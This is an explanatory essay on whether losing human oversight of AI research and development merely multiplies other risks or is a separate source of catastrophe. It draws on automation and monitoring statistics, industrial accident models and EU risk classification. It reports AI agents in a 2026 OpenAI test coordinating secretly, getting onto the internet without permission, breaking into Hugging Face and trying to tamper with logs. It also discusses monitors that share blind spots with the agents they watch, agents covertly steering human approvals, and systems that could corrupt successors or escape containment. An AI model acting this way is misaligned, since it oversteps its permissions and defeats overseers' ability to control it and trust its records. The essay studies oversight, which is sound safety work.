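# Loss of human oversight in AI development: a multiplier of other risks or a separate source of catastrophe?

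## What human supervision of AI development is and how much of it remains

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. For most of the field's history, people carried out every step. Since 2025, the leading companies, including Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), have given their own AI systems a fast-growing share of this work, so each generation of models helps build the next. People check a shrinking share of the result. Whether this loss of supervision is a danger in itself, or only makes other dangers harder to stop, depends on what supervision does and how much of it has been lost.

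### Work, review and decisions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them. They design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines and with someone watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a rougher split by job title. Research scientists tend to pick hypotheses, set priorities and allocate computing power, while research engineers write and debug the code. So far, AI has been most useful for the engineers' work.

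When a team tests whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor) can write the code and run the experiment. A second agent can check the code and read the log of what the first one did. A third could decide whether the method goes into the company's next model, or whether that model is fit for release. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call this delegation "handoff" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, and track the work, the review and the decisions separately. The decisions include choosing research questions and approving steps that would do severe or lasting damage if they were wrong, such as releasing a model or loosening the monitoring of agents.

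A company could let AI write all of its code and lose little supervision, provided that people still read and understood it. The company could also lose a great deal of supervision while keeping every decision formally in human hands, if the people approving the decisions had seen only an AI's summary.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI development as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. An engineer who can halt a training run but cannot tell when to do so meets only one of these conditions, as does an expert who foresees a problem but has no say in the process.

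They ultimately care about the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both amounts from capacity, meaning the expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools that make oversight possible. In a made-up example, agents submit 1,000 code changes a day, and 100 of them touch something dangerous enough to need a careful human reading. The staff have the time and skill to read 80, but because of a deadline they read only 30. The gap is then 70, and hiring more reviewers would do nothing about the 50 changes that the existing staff could have read but skipped.

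In practice, nobody can give a figure for how much oversight is needed, because people disagree about how much delay and expense a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore discuss only changes in the need for oversight.

Automation can both narrow and widen the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not tolerate. Researchers whom agents free from routine coding could spend the time on review, though they could also spend it making models more capable, which would increase the need for review. Better systems may also make fewer mistakes. But agents produce code and experiments faster than people can, staff who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential. Chan and colleagues do not settle which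 effects are stronger, and they ask companies to collect the data that would show this.

### What oversight is there to catch

These errors come mainly from misalignment, misuse and accidents. Each is a hazard, meaning it can start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The best-known case inside a company came in 2026, when OpenAI assigned cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident to illustrate how misaligned systems might escape containment.

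Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. For example, an employee or an intruder might cultivate a hidden goal in a model during training. The resulting model would also be misaligned, so misuse and misalignment overlap. An accident is harm that no human or AI intended. For example, an agent might introduce a bug into the code of a safety test, and a hurried team might accept the change, allowing a dangerous model to pass. This is plausible, since Anthropic has acknowledged, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

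### How much supervision is left

People have handed most of the coding over to AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that it had passed 90% by November.

Code is a crude measure of research, and in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index built from internal work records. The index uses a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Indian Express'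 *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

By definition, a person still supervises the work in the 26%, at least nominally. The index measures how far people have withdrawn from the individual steps, not how well they supervise from that distance. Pistillo and colleagues also note that, because the index is an average, it can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

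The number of agents makes close supervision hard, regardless of anyone's intentions. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Financial Express reported in *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* that agents' working hours across the company overtook people's in March and were about six times as high by August, with a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisations. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November. Anthropic researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

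So other AI systems do most of the reviewing. An automated monitor screens agents' actions on Anthropic's main platform before they take effect. In August it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A slower system later reads transcripts (the records of what agents did) and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reach a person.

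Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work backwards to it:

- The slower system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. If 100,000 flags a week are 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the total is between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week.
- People read about 50. Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and fifty out of 100 million is 0.00005%.

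That is at most one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 report that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to further review. That share is higher but still tiny, and the two companies may not count sessions in the same way.

The one-in-a-million figure covers only one platform and one channel, the dedicated safety review. It excludes the agent output that engineers read when they direct agents themselves. The 50 transcripts are also not a random sample, since they are the ones that the automated filters rank highest. Reading them could reveal a large part of the serious trouble if the filters rank well, but it will reveal none of the trouble that falls in a blind spot the filters share with the agents they watch. Although the share that people read is roughly known, the share of errors they miss is unknown, because nobody has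 published a test of how many deliberately planted errors get past the human reviewers at the end of the chain.

Effective supervision depends on speed as well as coverage. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A large incident would be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which reviewers would need almost two years to clear at 50 a week, though a company in an emergency could presumably work faster.

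How much human oversight these numbers show also depends on how one counts review by AI. Chan and colleagues, in the March paper, count monitoring tools as part of the capacity for oversight, while Pistillo and colleagues count passing review to AI as part of the handoff. In August, Anthropic screened every agent action on its main platform, but its safety reviewers read only a millionth of the transcripts. Which of these facts matters more depends on how far the monitors can be trusted, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge.

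Of the parts of human supervision, decision-making has shifted least to AI. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff (chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of a company's safety policy) still make the consequential choices about what to train and release. AI systems are taking over some decisions below that level. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful part left to a human. Anthropic has said it is considering a rule that would reserve certain decisions for people, but has not said which ones. Human approval may also be a weaker check than it appears. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour an option chose that option 86% of the time.

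### How far automation may go

Informed people disagree about where this ends. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. Toner and colleagues sorted what they heard into four models:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and human involvement falls toward zero.
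- **Fizzle.** Automation proceeds in much the same way, but the returns are too small to sustain the process and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** The name comes from a rule in computer science about how the parts of a system that nobody has sped up limit the whole. AI automates coding and the running of experiments, while tasks such as devising new research programmes stay with people and set the pace.
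- **Expanding pie.** Each round of automation turns up new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and people remain central even if progress is very fast.

Each has a different effect on supervision. The last two keep people in the process, but those people may not review it well. In the fizzle model, supervision could shrink a good deal without the systems becoming much more dangerous than they are now, so falling supervision is not by itself a sign of rising danger.

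The participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it is. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the question in advance, because each camp can readily explain results that seem to contradict its view. People who expect a plateau can say that the tasks AI has taken over so far were the easy ones to specify, while those who expect an explosion can say that better software tools will remove the remaining bottlenecks.

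The newest outside evidence fits that diagnosis fairly well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). It also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. One would expect these findings under Amdahl's law, but also a year or two before an intelligence explosion.

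The companies' intentions are clearer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) argues that such goals lead directly to less human oversight, because people do not have enough attention to monitor all the agents the companies hope to run. There is also an economic incentive to remove people from the process, since Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has conceded it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors.

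### Two readings of the trend

Writers concerned about the loss of oversight describe the danger in two ways, and often switch between them without saying so. In the first, the loss of oversight is a risk multiplier. It doesn't start a catastrophe, but it raises the chance that misalignment, misuse or an accident ends in one. Without those hazards, it would do no harm. Toner and colleagues describe the danger this way when they say that less involvement by researchers would make it harder for companies to identify and prevent the harms their systems pose.

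On the other reading, loss of oversight could cause a catastrophe even if every other hazard were absent. AI development might, for example, drift in a direction that no person chose, or involve so few people that nobody is left to object to what the company's leaders want. Loss of oversight would then need its own entry in a list of risks and its own share of the total probability.

Chan and colleagues use both readings in one passage of the September paper. They list three ways in which an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less, would raise the risks from AI. The second is the loss of oversight and control. They write that weaker oversight would end up "compounding the above challenges and severely increasing the risk of losing control" over highly capable systems. "Compounding the above challenges" describes a multiplier,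 but the rest of the phrase, under a heading of its own, looks more like a separate danger.

Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It is an outcome that loss of oversight may or may not lead to. Chan and colleagues describe a route from one to the other in which misaligned systems corrupt the training of their successors or get past containment measures, so someone who favours the multiplier reading could argue that it covers loss of control too. They also list loss of control under their first heading, about progress that outruns society's ability to adapt, so adding up a probability for each heading would risk counting it twice.

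This ambiguity does little harm in a paper meant to alert policymakers, since either reading gives them reason to pay attention. But it matters a good deal to anyone drawing up a list of risks. The paper's wording cannot resolve it, so they would need to ask what danger would remain if human supervision disappeared and the other hazards did too.

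## How to tell a hazard from a failed safeguard

Safety engineers and human-extinction researchers have long had to decide when a missing precaution counts as a danger in its own right. They use different tests, which don't all give the same answer for lost oversight of AI development.

### Total risk with and without a factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord separates existential risks from existential risk factors. An existential risk, such as an asteroid strike, could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, while a risk factor need not be able to do so. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor very broadly, as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it.

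Ord measures a factor by the difference it makes to the total:

contribution of a factor = total risk with the factor at its present level − total risk with the factor at its minimum

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord illustrated the idea with war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of it, or a little under two percentage points. He put the risk from asteroids far below 1%. So working to prevent such a war may do more for humanity's survival than working to deflect asteroids, even if the war would never kill everyone by itself.

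For AI development, the factor would be the oversight gap, and its minimum is zero. Lost oversight then contributes the amount by which total risk would fall if somebody closed the gap and changed nothing else. Nobody can currently estimate that amount, but the formula defines what needs to be estimated.

Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total risk, because they overlap. Suppose AI development has only one hazard, with a 10% chance of producing a catastrophic error, and supervision catches half of such errors. The total risk is then 5%. Eliminating the hazard would remove all five percentage points, and so would making supervision perfect, so the two contributions add up to ten points. Both figures are correct, because each measures what one change would achieve by itself, but after either change the other would achieve nothing. Contributions can also add up to less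 than the total. If two dangers are each certain to cause a catastrophe, removing only one makes no difference, so the contribution of each is zero.

Ord is wary of a related argument about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters do together what neither could do alone. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. The multiplier reading of lost oversight also needs two things to go wrong, but it cannot be dismissed on the same grounds because weak supervision is already a standing condition. Safety reviewers read only a tiny share of agents' transcripts, so the chance of a dangerous error occurring under weak supervision is not much smaller than the chance of the error itself. Dangerous errors and weak supervision are also likely to increase together, because handing more research to AI reduces human review while producing more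 capable systems.

Ord's measure cannot distinguish a multiplier from an independent source. We can calculate the same difference for an asteroid, a war or misalignment, and Ord counts this as an advantage because it allows a fair comparison between them. In the example above, perfect supervision removes five points of risk, all of which come from the hazard. If there were no hazard, and the absence of supervision somehow caused catastrophe 5% of the time by itself, the figure would still be five points. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at how the harm comes about.

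### Barriers and what they hold back

Engineers in the oil and chemical industries often use a bow-tie diagram to tell hazards from failed safeguards. The "top event" at the centre is the moment when people lose control of something dangerous, such as when petrol escapes from a tank. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the possible consequences are on the right. Lines run from each threat through the top event to the consequences, and the safeguards sit on these lines as barriers. Misalignment, misuse and accidents would all belong on the left, because they start the chain of events.

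The diagram has a separate place for whatever weakens a barrier. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022), a guide from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses the term "escalation factor" for a condition that increases risk by defeating a barrier or making it less effective. An escalation factor is very close to a risk multiplier.

Beginners often list failed barriers as threats. Wolters Kluwer (2022), a company that sells software for drawing bow ties, says this happens because a safeguard has been in place for so long that people forget it was not part of the original operation. It advises asking why the safeguard exists, which leads back to the threat. A threat must also be sufficient to cause the top event by itself. For example, people review AI-written code because it may contain a bug or a deliberate back door. The bug and the back door are threats, while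 missing review is a failed barrier and doesn't belong with them on the left side of the diagram.

Not everything that companies call a safeguard qualifies as a barrier. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) summarises an industry guide that requires a barrier to be effective (able to stop the threat completely), independent of the threat and of the other barriers, and open to audit. An active barrier also needs three working parts, one to detect the problem, one to decide what to do and one to act. The paper shows a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers before the top event and 32 after it. Long lists like this can persuade managers that an accident is impossible. Under the stricter rules, each path from a threat to the top event usually has between one and five barriers. Training and staff competence don't count, because they keep the real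 barriers in working order but cannot stop anything by themselves.

Human oversight of AI development does rather badly by these standards:

- It can detect a problem and still be slow to act, as when OpenAI's staff took hours to stop a run that the monitor had already flagged.
- An AI monitor that shares blind spots with the agents it watches is not independent of the threat.
- Outsiders cannot audit the human reviewers without published tests of how many errors they miss.

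Under the barrier model, the decline in engineers' detailed knowledge of their own code would count as a condition that weakens a barrier. Companies are losing a safeguard, perhaps not a very good one, but the loss of oversight is not itself a threat.

### One explosion, two classifications

An accident at an English oil depot shows how much depends on the choice of model. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at Buncefield in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), describes the causes of the accident. At 3.05 in the morning the gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. The three alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the petrol got too high, but it needed a padlock to hold a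 lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and had left it off. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

In a bow-tie diagram, the threat is the flow of petrol into a tank with no room for it. The gauge with its alarms is one barrier and the switch is another, and both failed. The regulators also found that control-room staff had little influence over the flow in two of the site's three pipelines, were handling more fuel than before, and had got used to working to the alarms. When the gauge had stuck before, neither managers nor contractors had responded effectively. These findings belong in the diagram as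 conditions that weakened the barriers.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that such an account leaves out too much. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) sets out her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer program or a whole management team, acts on its picture of the state of a process and relies on feedback to keep that picture accurate. Safety means enforcing constraints on the process, for instance that the petrol must never rise above a certain level. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, perhaps because the controller's picture is wrong or because nobody gave a controller the job. Leveson therefore measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by the likelihood and severity of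 failures. STAMP treats missing control as the cause of an accident, rather than as a gap that lets some other cause through.

Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, re-examined the accident using a method based on STAMP. The analysis starts from two missing control actions (neither the supervisor nor the automatic switch closed the valve) and traces their causes. The gauge had developed 14 faults in three months, but the staff had not reported them to the operations manager, whose duties overlapped with the terminal manager's. The company that ordered the system, the contractor that installed it and the supplier of the switch had no shared statement of what the switch was for, so the rule about the padlock never reached the people who needed it. Elliott adds that a better design would not have needed the padlock.

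| What happened | In a bow tie | In STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol kept flowing into a full tank | Threat | The process that needed control |
| The gauge stuck | Failed barrier | Missing feedback to the supervisor |
| The switch had no padlock | Failed barrier | A constraint that the supplier never passed on |
| Gauge faults did not reach the manager | Condition that weakened a barrier | Inadequate control by management, and part of the cause |

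Someone who learned safety engineering from bow-tie diagrams would therefore call lost oversight a failed safeguard, while someone who learned it from Leveson would call it a cause of accidents. It doesn't follow that STAMP, Leveson's accident model, supports the second reading of the trend, in which lost oversight is an independent source of catastrophe.

*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) defends the best-known barrier model, James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several slices line up. In this model, each failed barrier is a necessary cause (the accident would not have happened without it) but not a sufficient one (it could not bring about the accident by itself). Hopkins thinks Leveson's approach is very similar, although she presents it as a rival. If he is right, the two sides agree that the Buncefield depot would not have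 exploded if the switch had worked, and that a switch without a padlock could not have caused the explosion if there had been no petrol there. They differ in how they classify the switch's failure. Leveson calls it a cause, while bow-tie users reserve the left side of the diagram for whatever the switch was there to stop.

Still, STAMP does account for something that the barrier model handles badly. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands while staff were restarting it after maintenance. The procedure required them to warm the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because earlier tests had shown that it didn't. The composition of the catalyst had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and the pressure rose. According to Leveson, the protection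 devices worked as designed, and one of them, meant to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, made things worse by closing the outlet through which the gas could have escaped.

A list of broken safeguards would not explain Moerdijk, because the threat itself had not always existed. It arose through changes that nobody was tracking. A bow tie with "catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene" on the left and a gap where a barrier should have been would hide this. If missing control can let new hazards into a system, it does more than a stuck gauge, which only lets existing hazards through. The same might be true of missing control over AI development.

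There is some reason to prefer Leveson's model for a process like this one. ICAO's own guide to bow ties warns that they work best for hardware and simple systems with little software or human involvement, and that they risk oversimplifying highly automated ones. AI research is far from a simple hardware system. Leveson also reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant between a STAMP-based method and HAZOP, a standard technique that looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve cut-off that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team identified the problem with less than half the people and time, and without having heard about the fire. The comparison covers only one plant, Leveson invented the approach that did better, and HAZOP is not a bow tie. Still, it suggests that people who look for deviations can miss a control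 that was never installed.

### The removal test

To tell a hazard from a failed safeguard, it helps to ask whether a catastrophe could still happen if the safeguard were missing and every other hazard were removed. Asking what would have prevented an accident cannot separate the two, because both the petrol and the broken switch were necessary for the explosion at Buncefield.

At Buncefield, the stuck gauge and the missing padlock would have harmed nobody if petrol had not been flowing into the tank. With petrol flowing and no gauge or switch at all, the tank would still have overflowed. By this test, the flow of petrol is a hazard and the missing safeguards are a multiplier.

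For AI development, we can write the test as a formula. Let the hazard rate, h, be the chance over some period that a hazard produces an error that would be catastrophic if nobody corrected it. Let the catch rate, c, be the chance that supervision detects and corrects such an error in time. Some further risk may exist only because human supervision is missing, and belong to no other hazard. Call this the separate term, s. As long as the probabilities are small, the total is roughly

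total risk = h × (1 − c) + s

If h is zero, the first part is zero however bad supervision is, and only s remains. That remainder is zero if loss of oversight only multiplies other risks, and greater than zero if it is a separate source of catastrophe.

The most ordinary kind of supervision catches mistakes. Reviewing code that contains no errors prevents nothing, and neither does reading the transcripts of agents that never misbehave. If all supervision were of this kind, losing it would multiply other risks but would not be a separate source of catastrophe.

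But the result of this test depends on what we remove. Under the usual definitions, misuse, misalignment and accidents cover practically everything, because any intended catastrophe counts as misuse or misalignment and any unintended one counts as an accident. If we remove all three, nothing remains for lost oversight to cause, so s is zero whatever the world is like. That result would favour the multiplier reading only because of how its defenders define "accident".

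To keep the test from being trivial, we should remove only hazards that we can describe without mentioning the missing supervision, such as a bug in a safety test, a stolen password or a model with a hidden goal. "AI development went somewhere that no person chose" doesn't qualify, because it describes only the absence of people. Any catastrophe of that kind belongs in s, even though we could also call it an accident.

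The answer also depends on when we remove the hazards. If someone at Moerdijk had replaced the catalyst with the original, non-reactive version the day before the restart, there would have been no explosion, and the missing tests would have looked like a pure multiplier. But if someone had replaced it many years earlier and the plant had then carried on as before, with nobody checking the changes, the hazard could have come back. Similarly, if every AI system were perfectly aligned today and people then stopped supervising how those systems build their successors, misalignment might reappear. Holding h at zero forever assumes that this cannot happen, which is one of the main points in dispute.

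The test has two versions. The first holds the other hazards at zero throughout, so any risk that remains is independent of them in the strictest sense. The second removes only the hazards that exist at the start, then lets the process run unsupervised. A condition that is harmless in the first version but not in the second does not start a catastrophe directly, but it creates the hazards that do. It is therefore more than the kind of multiplier that a stuck gauge is, although on a strict reading every eventual catastrophe would still be due to misalignment. Supervision catches errors, shapes successor systems and acts as a check on power, and the test may well give different results for each of these functions.

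### Whether the distinction is only framing

Some people doubt that any of this sorting is worthwhile. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, argues that there may be no meaningful difference between a risk and a factor. Part of the argument is mathematical. Let X be a catastrophe and Y a factor that makes it more likely:

- To say that Y raises the probability of X is to say that P(X given Y) is greater than P(X).
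- This is true exactly when P(X and Y) is greater than P(X) × P(Y).
- That condition treats X and Y alike, so it is also true exactly when P(Y given X) is greater than P(Y).

If an oversight gap makes a catastrophe more likely, then learning that a catastrophe had happened would also make it more likely that there had been an oversight gap. So we can't tell from the probabilities alone which is the risk and which is the factor.

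The post also argues that the same thing can be both a risk and a risk factor. Climate change might ruin civilisation directly, or it might leave people more exposed to other dangers. Or suppose that a pandemic kills most of humanity and a war then kills the survivors. We normally think of pandemics as risks and wars as risk factors, but here the war completes the extinction. One could extend this to AI. A misaligned system might cause a catastrophe by helping a terrorist build a weapon, in which case misalignment would be a factor in the terrorist's misuse of AI. And if our only goal is to make catastrophe less likely, it is unclear why anything except its total probability should matter.

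A commenter on the post answers the mathematical argument by comparing it to Newton's second law. That equation, force equals mass times acceleration, is also symmetrical and doesn't mark the force as the cause, yet a sofa's movement doesn't cause someone to push it. To find the cause, we have to ask what happens when somebody intervenes, an idea the commenter credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Repairing the switch at Buncefield would have prevented the explosion, but cleaning up after the explosion would not have repaired the switch.

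The objection is partly right, because what we call a factor depends partly on what we are trying to manage. A biosecurity official treats great-power conflict as an external factor, while a diplomat trying to prevent a nuclear war treats bioterrorism as one. Similarly, an alignment researcher at an AI company may regard the number of reviewers as background, and the head of the review team may regard alignment the same way. Neither is mistaken. But a person's job has no bearing on whether a catastrophe could still happen after everyone had dealt with the other hazards.

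Although only the total risk matters in the end, we need to know how it breaks down to work out what a policy would do to it. For example, two worlds could each have a total risk of 5%. In the first, all of it comes from hazards that get past supervision. In the second, those hazards account for three percentage points, and loss of oversight as a separate source of risk accounts for the other two. Eliminating every hazard would reduce the risk to zero in the first world and to 2% in the second, while restoring perfect supervision would reduce it to zero in both. So the distinction matters most to someone who hopes that better alignment will eventually make human supervision unnecessary, because they would be right only in the first world.

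The classification also affects how the total risk is calculated. If lost oversight is a multiplier, each hazard's probability already includes it through the miss rate, and a separate entry would count the same scenarios twice. If it is a separate source of catastrophe, leaving it out would make the total too low. The forum post gets a calculation of this kind wrong by suggesting that the total probability of a factor is the sum of its probabilities given each of several risks. The law of total probability requires multiplying each of those probabilities by the chance of the risk in question, and it works only if the risks don't overlap. If the multiplication is left out or the risks overlap, the result can be greater than one.

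Finally, there is a practical reason to keep the categories apart. Almost everything has some effect on total risk, including the quality of schools. Ord worries that people will use the concept of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, and that effort will move away from neglected problems. A list of AI risks could have the same effect if it included a separate entry for every condition that makes things worse.

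### Where AI risk lists draw the line

People who write such lists have not settled on a rule. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (2023), an influential early attempt, has four categories: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs correspond fairly well to misuse and misalignment. The other two are mostly about the conditions under which companies and governments work, such as competitive pressure to skip precautions or a poor safety culture. Without accidents, misuse and misalignment, a poor safety culture seems likely to do little harm. The paper sorts the causes of catastrophe, so it can reasonably list a hazard beside a condition that makes hazards worse. But nobody should put a probability on each of the four and add them up.

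The European Union changed how it classified automated AI research between drafts of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission announced the first draft in November 2024, it highlighted a taxonomy of "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the list included loss of control and, as a separate item, the automated use of models for AI research and development. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the draft described systemic risks by type, nature and source, and that automated use was one of the types.

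The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The ability to automate AI research has moved to a long list of sources of risk, as has the "level of human oversight", which is listed as a contextual factor. The description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models as one way it might come about.

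Listing lost oversight as a source of systemic risk does not commit the Code to the multiplier reading. The Code separates outcomes from the factors that contribute to them, so its list of sources can include both something that starts a catastrophe and something that fails to stop one. Misalignment, poor infrastructure security and the ability to carry out cyberattacks are also on the list. The Code defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination" with others. This definition covers lost oversight both as an independent source ("alone") and as a multiplier ("in combination").

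The wording about oversight is also narrow. The Code gives the degree of a model's autonomy as its example, and lists the item under a heading about a model's configuration, its properties and the context in which a company puts it on the market. This fits a chatbot that can spend its user's money without asking better than it fits a laboratory where agents write the next model's training code. The Code covers the laboratory through a different requirement. A company must reassess its safety framework if it has reason to think that a material change in how it develops models will make the risks unacceptable, or if its safeguards are likely to become much less effective. Replacing human reviewers with AI could meet either condition.

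Reclassifying automated research from a risk to a source of risk changes what a company must do. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company has to write scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It only has to take sources into account while doing so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the same sequence, from looking for risks and their sources to judging whether the risks are acceptable. If automated research had kept its own entry, companies would have had to assess it separately from loss of control, and many of the scenarios would have been the same. The final version avoids that duplication, but it also allows a company to follow the Code without asking how much risk its own loss of oversight adds, provided that it considers oversight somewhere in its analysis of the four specified risks.

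Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the evidence. The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning broad social effects such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, and lost oversight of AI development has no heading of its own. This arrangement is closer to the barrier model than the 2023 categories are, because malicious use and malfunctions can both start a chain of harm. A company using the report as a checklist would consider lost oversight mainly when thinking about how a malfunction might escalate. That placement is right if s is zero, but otherwise the list omits the risk that lost oversight creates by itself.

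## Supervision as error correction: the case for calling its loss a multiplier

Lost oversight is most plausibly a pure multiplier, with a separate term s of zero, if supervisors' only job is to catch errors that something else has produced. A company that stopped checking its AI systems' work would then resemble a newspaper that fires its proofreaders, which lets more misprints reach readers but doesn't create any.

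### From an error to a catastrophe

In the earlier example, an agent introduces a bug into a safety test, so that dangerous models pass. To catch the bug, a reviewer (a person or another AI system) has to look at that change and recognise what is wrong with it. Somebody with authority, such as the engineer responsible for the test or the executive who approves releases, then has to reject the change or hold back the model before it can do any damage. If all this happens, the company loses an afternoon of work, but if any step fails, a dangerous model can pass the test and cause harm.

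The catch rate, c, covers this whole sequence, so it is the product of three chances:

c = chance that a reviewer looks × chance that the reviewer then recognises the error × chance that someone then stops it in time

If each of these three chances is 90%, the catch rate c is only about 73%. To catch 90% of dangerous errors, a company would need about 96.5% at every step. The catch rate also can't be higher than the lowest of the three chances. If staff intervene in time on only half of a monitor's alerts, c is only 50%, even if the monitor reads everything and recognises every error.

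### What a lower catch rate does to the total

With s at zero and a separate entry for each hazard, the formula for total risk becomes

R ≈ Σ h(1 − c)

R is the total risk over a stated period, and Σ means the sum over all hazards. As before, h is the hazard rate and c is the catch rate, so 1 − c is the miss rate, the share of dangerous errors that supervision fails to correct in time. The sum slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts the small chance that two hazards both end in catastrophe.

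The hazard rates below are made up for illustration.

| Hazard | Hazard rate (h) | Risk at a 90% catch rate | Risk at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Misuse | 2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Accidents | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Total | 7% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

The total risk rises fivefold, although nobody has added a hazard or made an existing one worse. The risk depends on the share of errors that supervision misses, and when the share it catches falls from 90% to 50%, the share it misses rises from one in ten to one in two. The same drop multiplies the risk more when supervision starts out better. A fall from 99% to 90% is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the risk by ten.

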